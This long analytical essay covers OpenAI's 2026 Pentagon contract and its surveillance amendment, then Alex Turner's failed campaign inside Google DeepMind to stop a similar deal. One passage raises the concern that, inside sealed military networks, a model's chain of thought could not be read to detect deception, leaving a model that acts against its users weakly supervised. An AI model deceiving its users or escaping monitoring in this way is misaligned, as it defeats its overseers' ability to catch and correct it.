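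The signatories wanted their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands, as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Sam Altman had apparently already stopped refusing. He contacted Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, one day after Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and OpenAI and the Pentagon had a framework within 24 hours. OpenAI accepted "all lawful use", the phrase Anthropic was resisting. This timeline is from the New York Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*.

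On Friday, February 27, Altman said publicly that he shared Anthropic's red lines. Hours later he announced that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Any employee who had taken his statement as support for the letter had good reason to feel misled.

Altman said he had hurried in order to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry. He opposed the supply-chain risk designation and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, including Anthropic.

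### The gap in the original terms

OpenAI published part of the contract on Saturday in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company said the agreement protected three red lines: no use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. But the published text allowed the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes", and most of the limits that followed only referred to existing law or Pentagon policy.

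The contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Critics soon noticed that this might not cover records bought from data brokers, the gap in the law that Amodei had warned about. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan (*OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, 2026) that no law currently stops the government from using AI to analyse such records in bulk. Anthropic's talks had reportedly broken down largely over this kind of analysis.

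Altman took questions on X on Saturday night and admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company could not stop an agency from buying data, but that the contract contained a binding prohibition on mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026) reported both remarks in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*.

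Mulligan did not reply when people asked where the contract contained that prohibition. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, could not name a clause either. He said the company and the Pentagon both interpreted the contract as prohibiting bulk collection and analysis, and that OpenAI's lawyers would explain further in the coming days (Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*). A shared interpretation has some value while both sides hold it, but it would be hard to enforce against a later official who read the contract differently.

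### What OpenAI added on Monday

On Monday, March 2, Altman told staff in an internal post that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He then shared the post on X, with two new contract clauses on surveillance. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop*, Altman had approached Michael to rework the contract.

| Subject | Terms published on February 28 | Changes announced on March 2 |
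|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | None |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with" the listed laws | No "intentional" use for domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Purchased data | No explicit limit | The Pentagon "understands" the new limit to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired" personal information |
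| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence work must follow existing law | OpenAI says agencies such as the NSA cannot use the models without a further contract change, but published no clause |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law or policy "requires human control" | None |

The reference to commercially acquired data, added by Monday night, was the clearest improvement. On Saturday, Mulligan had been unable to point to anything in the contract that dealt with such data. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new language "a significant improvement" on surveillance, in a post quoted in Nolan's (2026) *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*.

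The word "intentionally" drew the most criticism. US agencies have long distinguished between surveillance aimed at Americans and "incidental" collection, which means gathering Americans' data while watching someone else. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cited an exchange from 2013, when a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "Not wittingly". Edward Snowden's leaks soon showed that the NSA routinely collected such data.

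If an analyst asked an OpenAI model to find everyone who met a foreign suspect, using purchased location records from millions of American phones, the Pentagon could say it was deliberately tracking only the foreigner. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card".

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" may weaken the clause further. It could mean that the ban applies in addition to those laws, or that it prohibits only what they already prohibit. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that the government has usually interpreted surveillance law loosely and tried to keep the courts from ruling on it. Tech Policy Press argued that the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful purpose" implies that it thinks some domestic mass surveillance is lawful.

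The sentence about purchased data also describes what the Pentagon "understands" the limit to mean. A plain prohibition would have been safer because it would have left less room to argue over whether the sentence creates a duty. The published clauses do not define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on Americans from government and commercial databases as surveillance. Carson cofounded a political group that receives some of its money from Anthropic, but lawyers without that connection made similar criticisms.

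### The promise about the NSA

The new clauses do not mention intelligence agencies. Altman said separately that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services, and that serving them would require "a follow-on modification to our contract". Mulligan said this also covered the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

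This promise was broader than the one staff had received over the weekend. Noam Brown, a prominent OpenAI researcher, had relayed Mulligan's assurance that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs much intelligence gathering and covert action. But the Defense Intelligence Agency also supports military operations under Title 10 and could have analysed purchased data under that title, which excluding whole agencies would prevent.

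OpenAI has not shown that the exclusion is in the contract. Carson said he did not believe the contract included it, because it would bar the models from urgent intelligence work such as analysis for the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said such a restriction belonged in a contract rather than a tweet.

Even if the exclusion is binding, OpenAI and the Pentagon can end it by signing another modification. Staff could object again, but only if they heard about the negotiation in time. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place". Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a separate contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, when it announced the exclusion. Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, once led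 Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time.

### No change on autonomous weapons

The open letter had asked for limits on both surveillance and autonomous killing, but the March amendment dealt only with surveillance. The weapons clause still bars the Pentagon from using the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control.

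Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, which drew on advice from an expert in national security law, found no statute that specifically regulates autonomous weapons, only Pentagon policy such as Directive 3000.09. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control over a certain type of weapon, the clause as published would seem to stop protecting against the use of that weapon without human control.

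OpenAI disagrees. It says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text cites the January 2023 version of the directive in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date. Bullock thought the contract seemed to hold the Pentagon to current interpretations of surveillance law, but he saw nothing that required it to keep its current weapons policy. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal campaign group, said that nothing in the weapons language "does anything at all to constrain" the Pentagon. Warren (2026), a US senator, quoted the passage in a letter to other AI suppliers.

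OpenAI's technical argument is stronger. The company supplies its models only through the cloud and says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is plausible for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its connection. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a weapon that stays online, and OpenAI would then have to rely on the contract and its other safeguards.

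### How OpenAI and the Pentagon answered the critics

OpenAI thought its critics were paying too much attention to the contract. Barak said people at Anthropic seemed to have had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", since any supplier depends partly on how the Pentagon interprets the terms. OpenAI also relied on what it called its safety stack, which includes software that blocks requests that cross a red line. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work alongside the Pentagon's users.

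These safeguards could be an advantage because they might let OpenAI notice a breach. Anthropic's contract limited the Pentagon's use of Claude, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used it. Dario Amodei nonetheless called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

The safety stack is useful only if OpenAI may block requests that the Pentagon considers lawful. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a version of the contract released under freedom of information law included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final contract did not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

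Altman told a staff meeting on Tuesday, March 3, that OpenAI could not weigh in on particular military operations and that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the models. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms, but vague wording makes that risky. If a court later found no breach, OpenAI might itself have broken the contract by terminating it.

A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The official said the Pentagon was always open to reasonable discussion, and that Anthropic had refused it because of "personal vendettas". But if purchased data was a major obstacle in the talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon gave OpenAI within days something it had been unwilling to give Anthropic. The Pentagon may have become more flexible after losing one supplier and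 seeing its replacement criticized, or it may have accepted the new sentence because the wording left it more freedom than Anthropic's would have. Outsiders cannot tell which without the full contract and Anthropic's rejected drafts.

### Whether the amendment was signed

Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the new language by the night of March 2 but had not formally signed it. The same day, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "going to amend" the deal, while the company's updated web page said that OpenAI and the Pentagon had "worked together to add additional language to our agreement".

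No public document gives the date OpenAI and the Pentagon signed the amendment. A procurement record on HigherGov, a contracts database, shows a March 31 modification to the entry for OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement, but not what changed. The modification may have added the new clauses or been purely administrative.

The Pentagon later released hundreds of pages of contract papers after a lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described an OpenAI amendment dated February 27, in which censors had blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section. The article did not report finding the March clauses. An OpenAI spokesperson said in September that the company's restrictions were "reflected in our signed agreement", but then listed the three red lines from February 28. Before it negotiated the new wording, OpenAI had already said that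 those red lines were protected.

OpenAI probably got the amendment signed, since announcing the wording and then leaving it out would have been very embarrassing. But on May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "any lawful use" of their AI on classified networks, and AI Today's *DOD expands classified AI work with eight companies, excluding Anthropic* lists OpenAI among them. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has said publicly whether OpenAI's May agreement kept the March clauses.

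### What OpenAI's staff said and did

Several employees criticised the deal under their own names. Leo Gao, who works on alignment, objected that OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and then added "window dressing" to make it look as if there were further limits. On Monday morning, before Altman announced the new terms, the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X, "i personally don't think this deal was worth it." Nearly 500,000 people viewed the post. McLaughlin later called the internal discussion "overwhelming", but was proud that employees could speak openly.

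Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wanted "independent legal counsel" to examine the new clauses, and shared analyses for and against them. Other employees supported letting outside lawyers read the full contract and report back to staff. The employees' main weakness was that they were being asked to trust a contract they could not read, and this review would have addressed it. There is no public sign that OpenAI agreed. It said government rules prevented it from publishing the full contract because the work was classified, and Mulligan told one critic on X that she was not "obligated to share contract language with you".

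Many staff did not oppose military work in general. In *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, one current employee told Gold that many colleagues thought the government needed support in its competition with China, but felt that OpenAI had rushed a very important contract. Some were annoyed that outsiders now treated Anthropic as heroic, although it had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years with little scrutiny. Brown publicly backed the revised terms. He also wanted democratic institutions to settle the remaining questions before intelligence agencies got access, and planned to become more involved in OpenAI's policy work.

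Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware, announced her resignation on March 7. She thought AI had an important role in national security, but wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She also said OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", as quoted in The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) gave her position as member of technical staff, though many headlines called her OpenAI's robotics chief. The Decoder (2026) later corrected its story to say she was not a researcher and did not lead robotics engineering.

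She announced her resignation five days after Altman published the new wording, so it cannot have caused the amendment. It shows, though, that the new wording did not satisfy everyone.

### Which pressure changed the contract

OpenAI's customers were also protesting that weekend. Removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent in a day, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. The figure does not show how many people left or how many of them had been paying. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, so OpenAI could see its customers moving to Anthropic, whose terms it had undercut.

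Staff had some influence. Altman wrote his admission of error for employees before sharing it with the public, and Kahn thought that executives meant some of their posts that weekend to calm staff. Employees could also credibly threaten to leave, since Anthropic was an obvious place for an unhappy OpenAI researcher to go.

But the staff letter had asked OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands, and in that it failed. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" anyway. The amendment also matches the lawyers' criticism much more closely than it matches the letter. Lawyers and policy experts had identified purchased data as a gap in the text, and OpenAI added a sentence about it. The signatories won no change on autonomous weapons, which they also cared about.

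Google had about six times as many signatories as OpenAI by February 28 but faced no comparable consumer revolt, and in April it still accepted any lawful use. This rough comparison suggests that the letter alone would not have been enough, although OpenAI is a much smaller company, so its 93 signatories may have represented a larger share of its workforce.

The pressures also reinforced one another. Reporters quoted Gao and McLaughlin as evidence that OpenAI's own researchers doubted the deal, which made it harder for the company to dismiss outside critics. Wang shared lawyers' analyses with a wider audience. Leaks about Altman's early approach to Michael made the company look worse to both staff and customers. Most likely, lawyers showed OpenAI what to fix, while staff and customers together made it too damaging to leave the text unchanged. No published evidence separates the effect of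 the staff from that of the customers.

Two other conditions made the change easier. Altman had the authority to reopen the contract himself, so employees did not need a sponsor to take their request to someone else. The Pentagon had also just broken with Anthropic and had good reason to keep OpenAI as the replacement. It could help Altman end the dispute by accepting two sentences about surveillance that it said it had never intended to carry out, while keeping "all lawful purposes" and the weapons clause unchanged.

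## Google DeepMind, 2026: the attempt to stop a Pentagon contract through Jeff Dean

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop Google from signing a Pentagon contract similar to OpenAI's. He doubted that he could persuade the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, directly, so he worked mainly through Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. OpenAI's staff needed no intermediary, because Sam Altman could reopen their company's contract himself. Dean publicly took Anthropic's side against the Pentagon, but Google signed anyway.

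Turner told the story in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, published on July 15, 2026. Other sources confirm parts of it. Dean's name is on a court brief, for example, and the New York Times reported on the petition that Turner organised. But Turner is the only source for the private conversations. He does not quote private messages without permission, and he describes them only briefly. This protects his former colleagues, but he acknowledges that it also prevents readers from judging whether he understood them correctly.

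### One engineer instead of a hundred

Turner's campaign began with immigration enforcement rather than the military. In January 2026, officers of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shot and killed at least two people. Turner discovered that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved, partly through other companies, and he wanted it to stop.

He considered the usual methods of protest and rejected them. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and he assumed its executives had prepared for sit-ins and strikes. He doubted they would care much even if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He thought perhaps ten of them would be enough. Then he remembered that Dean had criticised ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, on social media, and decided that Dean alone might be enough.

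Dean had joined Google as its 30th employee, developed some of its key algorithms and now co-led its work on Gemini. Turner guessed that a speech about ethics would not change Pichai's mind, since he was a businessman, but that he would listen if he might lose Dean.

Relying on one person also avoided a problem with coalitions. If several senior researchers threatened to resign together, Pichai could offer some of them a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. The others would no longer know who was still committed, and might give up too. But the plan would fail if Dean, whom Turner did not know, was unwilling. Turner also wondered why Google still had these contracts if Dean disliked ICE and had so much leverage. He thought it was partly because a chief scientist can't always get his way by threatening to quit.

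On February 9 Turner sent Dean a message. Dean suggested that he email three chief executives: Pichai, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud. Turner wrote to all three, arguing that the work raised human rights concerns and could damage Google's reputation. None replied. He then offered to meet Dean for lunch at any time and place, and Dean agreed to a date several weeks away.

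### The posts and the petition

Before they could meet, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. Journalists reported that Google was close to letting the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for all lawful purposes, and that it had already accepted those terms for unclassified work. Turner's more urgent goal was now to stop Google from signing a classified deal that permitted autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

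On February 26 he posted in a Google DeepMind discussion channel, urging the industry to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He kept posting over the following weeks, partly to show staff that they were not alone and to make it harder for Google's leaders to stay silent. He also knew that some senior people read the channel, so he could put arguments in front of them without telling them what to do. After OpenAI signed its deal, he explained the gaps in the deal's safeguards so that his colleagues would recognise similar wording if Google offered it.

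Turner understood that Google disapproved of staff organising through its large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted with a heart and wrote to them privately about a petition.

Turner addressed the petition to Dean, who he thought already cared about the issue but might not feel that it was his to deal with. He wanted Dean to know that DeepMind's researchers supported him. The signatories urged Dean to do all he could to prevent any deal that crossed "these basic red lines" (quoted in Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees write to company*). The red lines were surveillance of American citizens and autonomous weapons without human oversight.

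The New York Times counted more than 100 signatures, according to The Decoder, while Turner says about 250 people signed within a day or two. The newspaper may have seen an early copy. Turner had marked the petition as not public and says he never spoke to the press during the campaign, so somebody else presumably leaked it.

Many of the signatories opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone, but they asked Google only to protect Americans from it because they thought the company was more likely to agree to that. Turner later regretted this because they had given up part of what they wanted before negotiating.

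### The search for outside support

Turner was in Paris when he learned of the ultimatum, attending a conference run by IASEAI (the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI), a nonprofit founded in 2024. He hoped that a public statement from the scientists there, whom many DeepMind researchers respected, would encourage his colleagues to resist. He first approached Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the world. Bengio's office later told him, without giving a reason, that they would not make a statement.

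Stuart Russell seemed the obvious person to ask next because he chaired IASEAI's steering committee and had campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, and Turner had once worked in his lab. According to Turner, Russell agreed over lunch to make a statement, organise a vote of the association, and try to recruit Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

Russell was more cautious on stage that afternoon, in remarks that Turner recorded. He called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" and said the association would try to poll its members if there was time. But when Turner asked what he would say to Google and OpenAI, Russell answered that whether to take the same stand seemed to be "up to them". He defended a company's right to refuse without urging either company to do so. Mark Nitzberg, the association's interim executive director, then asked for a show of hands, and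 nearly everyone supported a statement on Anthropic's behalf.

Nitzberg had told Turner by text that the poll would close on Thursday night. If two-thirds of members agreed, Russell would sign a statement for the association, and otherwise he would sign a personal one. Turner paid $75 to join so that he could vote, but the poll never opened and no statement appeared.

Turner says Nitzberg kept giving him different reasons: the association needed more time to write a statement, it did not know which principle to cite, joining the news story had "pros and cons", and finally, Anthropic had made its own statement, so IASEAI no longer needed to. Turner asked for help many more times, including for private introductions to people at Google. Nitzberg refunded Turner's membership fee but, according to Turner, never answered a message Turner sent on March 30.

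The first reason is fair. IASEAI was two years old and had two days to agree on a position, and Russell had said the poll would depend on having enough time. But the dispute continued long after Anthropic's deadline, and Google did not sign for another two months. The association could have published something later or told its members it had dropped the poll.

The statement that members discussed might not have influenced Google much anyway. It would have defended Anthropic's right to set its own terms, and Google's executives could have agreed with it while accepting different terms for Google.

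### The court brief and the Pentagon's doubts

Dean did more in public than any of the scientists Turner had approached in Paris. On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders offer a court their views on a case. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had put it together. Turner recruited eight of the 18 Google DeepMind signatories, and Dean signed after Turner asked him to.

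The employees argued that punishing Anthropic would make the US less competitive in AI, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. According to Turner's summary, they also told the court that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate, even though they worked for its competitors.

They signed in a personal capacity, but Dean was one of Google's most senior figures, and the company had said little about the dispute. Google was also benefiting from its rivals' trouble. "Google gained the most ground and nobody's talking about it," the analyst Patrick Moorhead said in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026). Turner sent several memos to Google's lawyers suggesting that the company file its own brief, because the government could later make the same threat against Google. The company did not file one, although Microsoft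 did.

The brief had one reported effect on Google's negotiations. On March 18, the New York Times wrote that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Project Maven after staff protests. A former official who knew about the discussions said the Google signatures on the brief had added to these concerns. Some people in the administration worried that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again. Turner quotes the Times passage in *Why I left Google DeepMind* and reasonably takes some credit, since he had brought in Dean and several others.

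This is also the only visible effect of his campaign on the talks, and the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one anonymous former official, and Maven was probably the larger worry. Turner writes that the negotiations hit a snag partly because of the brief, but the passage he quotes describes officials' doubts and doesn't mention a delay.

Those doubts may not have helped his cause either. A customer that fears a supplier will back out can look elsewhere or insist on a contract that gives the supplier less room to object. The Pentagon eventually signed with Google, on terms that gave the company no veto over lawful operations. No public evidence shows whether the brief influenced those terms.

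Signing the brief was also easier for Dean than opposing Google's own contract, which Turner wanted him to do next. By signing, Dean had broken with Google's silence, and Turner thought this probably made things awkward among the executives, but the brief required nothing of Google. To oppose the contract, Dean would have had to confront Pichai.

### The lunch with Dean

During March, senior managers kept telling Turner not to worry. They said Google's leaders cared about these issues too and would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he expected the leaders to give in. Google had already complied with the government when less was at stake, for example by voluntarily giving ICE a student protester's account information. It also had many government contracts to protect and was exposed to antitrust action, and its AI principles had become too vague to constrain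 it.

Turner does not think the memo changed anyone's mind, though he was right about the outcome. The reassurance may have been sincere, but it gave anyone who believed it a good reason not to risk their career trying to prevent a deal they thought would not happen.

Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and had recently repeated it on social media, so Turner reasoned that Dean had, in a sense, already agreed to leave if Google signed such a deal. Turner asked several other senior employees for support, and they indicated that they would also take a firm stand if Dean confronted Pichai.

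Turner also wanted Dean to have something specific to ask for. If Dean said he could not stay and Pichai asked what would keep him, a vague answer would probably lead to a contract that only looked better. Turner took vacation days to write a 25-page proposal with contract language and a system for reviewing military deals.

They met at Google's headquarters in Mountain View on March 17. Turner has disclosed only that he proposed Dean as head of a new body to review the contracts and that Dean did not take up the idea. He otherwise refers readers to Dean's public conduct. Dean may have refused to confront Pichai, may have been raising the matter in his own way, or may have thought that a threat would fail. In any case, Turner no longer had a sponsor for his proposal.

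### The referral from Hassabis

Turner then spent about a week trying to get the proposal to Hassabis through layers of management. During that time he learned that one senior person, whom he does not name, was working hard to stop the deal. On April 1 he gave up on the management chain and messaged Hassabis directly.

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had not answered in February, but this time he told Turner to have two senior members of the policy staff evaluate the proposal. This must have looked like progress. But he does not seem to have set a deadline, and nothing obliged them to report back.

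Turner sent the proposal to two senior people and got no reply. When he reminded them a few days later, one referred him to more junior staff. The junior staff seemed excited about the proposal when he spoke to them about a week later, but said he would not hear back for months. Turner returned to the two senior people, and one asked him for updates as the situation developed.

He pointed out that they might not have months, because the Pentagon wanted "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts by July 8 and Google could sign at any time before then. He said he would accept a decision that Hassabis should not look at the proposal again, but he wanted them to decide. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but they read the message and did not reply.

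Only Turner has described these exchanges in any detail, and he acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he could not see. The policy staff may have known that the negotiations were too far along for a new proposal, or secrecy rules may have stopped them from saying so. Turner was also outside the talks, and nobody had asked him for a draft. Still, the referral let Google avoid his proposal without anyone having to reject it. Hassabis had passed it on, the junior staff had been encouraging, and the two people who could have sent it back to Hassabis never gave an opinion that Turner could answer.

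### The letter to Pichai and the signing

Other employees organised a letter to Pichai and announced on April 27 that more than 600 people from Google DeepMind, the cloud division and elsewhere had signed it. They asked him to refuse to make Google's AI available for any classified work (CBS News, *Hundreds of Google workers urge CEO to refuse classified AI work*). Quartz (2026) reported that they also wanted Google to disclose its military contracts and create an ethics board that included employees to evaluate future ones.

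The demand to reject classified work went much further than the petition to Dean, which had opposed only two uses. According to the organisers, quoted in AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. The Pentagon was insisting on "all lawful uses". The organisers thought that even Google's wording would be unenforceable, because Pentagon policy prevents outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems and classified work is secret by definition. They therefore saw no safe way for Google to do classified work for the time being.

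Turner signed the letter, although he thought refusing all classified contracts was the wrong line to draw. A complete ban would have been easier to monitor than a promise about particular uses. But it would also have kept Google out of the classified market, and Google could not have met the demand by changing the contract's wording.

The letter came too late to have much chance. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared shortly after noon in Washington that Monday. Google signed at 4 p.m. the same day, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg News. If that was also Washington time, the signing came less than four hours after the report, and Pichai had almost certainly already decided. He could hardly have missed the opposition, though, since the petition to Dean had been in the news for two months.

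Over the weekend Turner had heard rumours that a deal was close and had offered to help Dean with anything Dean thought wise. Turner learned of the signing at 11:45 p.m. from a Signal group chat. The contract reportedly mentioned both uses he had tried to rule out, but the parties agreed only that the AI "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight.

### How Google defended the deal

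Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, wrote to staff on Tuesday to defend the new agreement. The Verge's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026) quotes his argument that "staying engaged with governments", including on national security, would let democracies benefit from responsible technology. Value the Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* reports that he acknowledged employees' concerns but did not promise to change the policy or to be more open about the contract.

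Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, wrote on X that this was a "very different response" from the one Google gave over Maven in 2018. Walker wrote his memo to employees, but it may also have reassured the officials who had worried that Google would back out again.

Walker's argument is much like the one Hassabis had made in 2025. It is a reasonable case for working with the military. Google had also turned down some weapons work, leaving a Pentagon drone contest in February after an ethics review. But Turner's proposal would also have let Google work with the military. In his published words, Walker does not explain why staying engaged required Google to give up a say over the two uses that worried its staff.

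Google also said it was providing the Pentagon with API access, meaning the military's software would send requests to Gemini and get answers. Managers described this to staff as "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Turner found it misleading. An ordinary customer's requests go to Google, which can check them for misuse, but no commander would send secret plans to a company's computers. He guessed that Google would instead install Gemini inside the military's own isolated network, where Google could see nothing. Google has not published enough about the arrangement for outsiders to check his guess.

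Turner's work on AI safety gave him a second reason to worry about the isolation. One way developers check whether a model is deceiving them is to read its chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. Google's specialists could not read those notes in a sealed military data centre, and Turner feared that the military would have nobody trained to do it. If a future model did act against its users, it would be weakly supervised and have access to powerful people and equipment. He hoped the Pentagon would develop the expertise to monitor it.

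A reader of Turner's essay suggested that a company might do better to agree and then quietly fail to comply. Turner replied that this can be a smart strategy, but he saw no sign of it at Google, which had reportedly promised to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. He also couldn't think of a senior executive who would lead such an effort.

### The people who resigned

Several DeepMind scientists criticised the deal publicly, as IBTimes UK reported in *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner found he could no longer work. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, left on June 9 without another job, and was still unemployed when he wrote about it.

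In July he knew of only one other person who had left over the contract. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, wrote that Google's management had "lost its moral compass" and that his decision had become "unavoidable", as Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. His notice period was due to end in August.

Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who resigned in October, had first protested alone, using sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after the deal became public. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for routing power through electricity grids, and began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus. In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected their technology to benefit society. Biddle also interviewed her about unions as a means of dissent. A union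 gets its leverage from numbers, so it would be nearly the opposite of Turner's plan.

The BBC reported in October that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). But only three people who resigned over the contract have been publicly named. About a dozen resigned over Maven while Google was still deciding whether to renew it. The 2026 resignations could discourage the next contract, but they came too late to be used in bargaining over this one, which had already been signed.

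### Whether Dean threatened to leave

Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal and never seriously tried. "I'm comfortable guessing that Dean did not even threaten to walk," Turner wrote in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. If Dean had threatened to leave, Turner would have expected the contract to contain at least some binding limits.

He calls this a guess, and the contract's lack of binding limits is only weak evidence for it. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a security risk for insisting on such limits, so it might well have refused them to Google whatever Dean said to Pichai. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance beforehand that Dean would threaten to resign, and that binding limits would have followed 40 per cent of the time if he did and 5 per cent if he did not. The absence of limits should then lower the probability that he threatened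 to resign only from 30 per cent to about 21 per cent.

Turner's own account also includes a senior person who worked hard against the deal without visibly changing it. Dean may have worked against it privately too. If the organisers of the April letter were right, Google at first asked for limits on surveillance and weapons, so somebody inside the company must have wanted them.

Turner's better argument is that Dean was still at Google after the signing, so if he had threatened to leave, he did not carry out the threat at the time. Turner also met Dean, wrote to him during the last weekend, and says he left out private details that would have supported his case. In a later comment, he said his impression was that Dean had opposed the deal, but "not particularly firmly". Turner is probably right that Dean made no serious threat, but readers have to take much of that on trust.

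A threat from Dean might not have worked. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, so Dean could have succeeded only by persuading Pichai to give up the contract. Pichai would have had to weigh losing his chief scientist against the kind of retaliation Anthropic had suffered.

On August 5, just over three months after the signing, Google announced that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company called Discovery Loop with three colleagues. Dean said that Pichai had tried over several meetings to make them stay, but that they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. This supports Turner's belief that Google would work hard to keep Dean, but also shows that Google could plan for his absence. In the same reorganisation, described in SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the work on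 Gemini 4 and Hassabis became chairman and chief scientist.

Turner added a note to his essay praising Dean for honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked Dean's departure to the Pentagon. The praise seems generous, because although Dean no longer works for a company that supplies the military on these terms, he has not said that this is why he left. The departure was also amicable, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its computing power (Herzlich, 2026). Nothing Dean has said publicly gives Pichai reason to think that Google lost its chief scientist over the contract.

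## The contract terms proposed to Google and the terms it signed

Turner's 25-page proposal and the agreement Google signed six weeks after his lunch with Dean both cover autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and both rely on "appropriate" human control. But Turner defined the term and proposed ways to check that the customer complied, while the reported passages of Google's agreement do neither.

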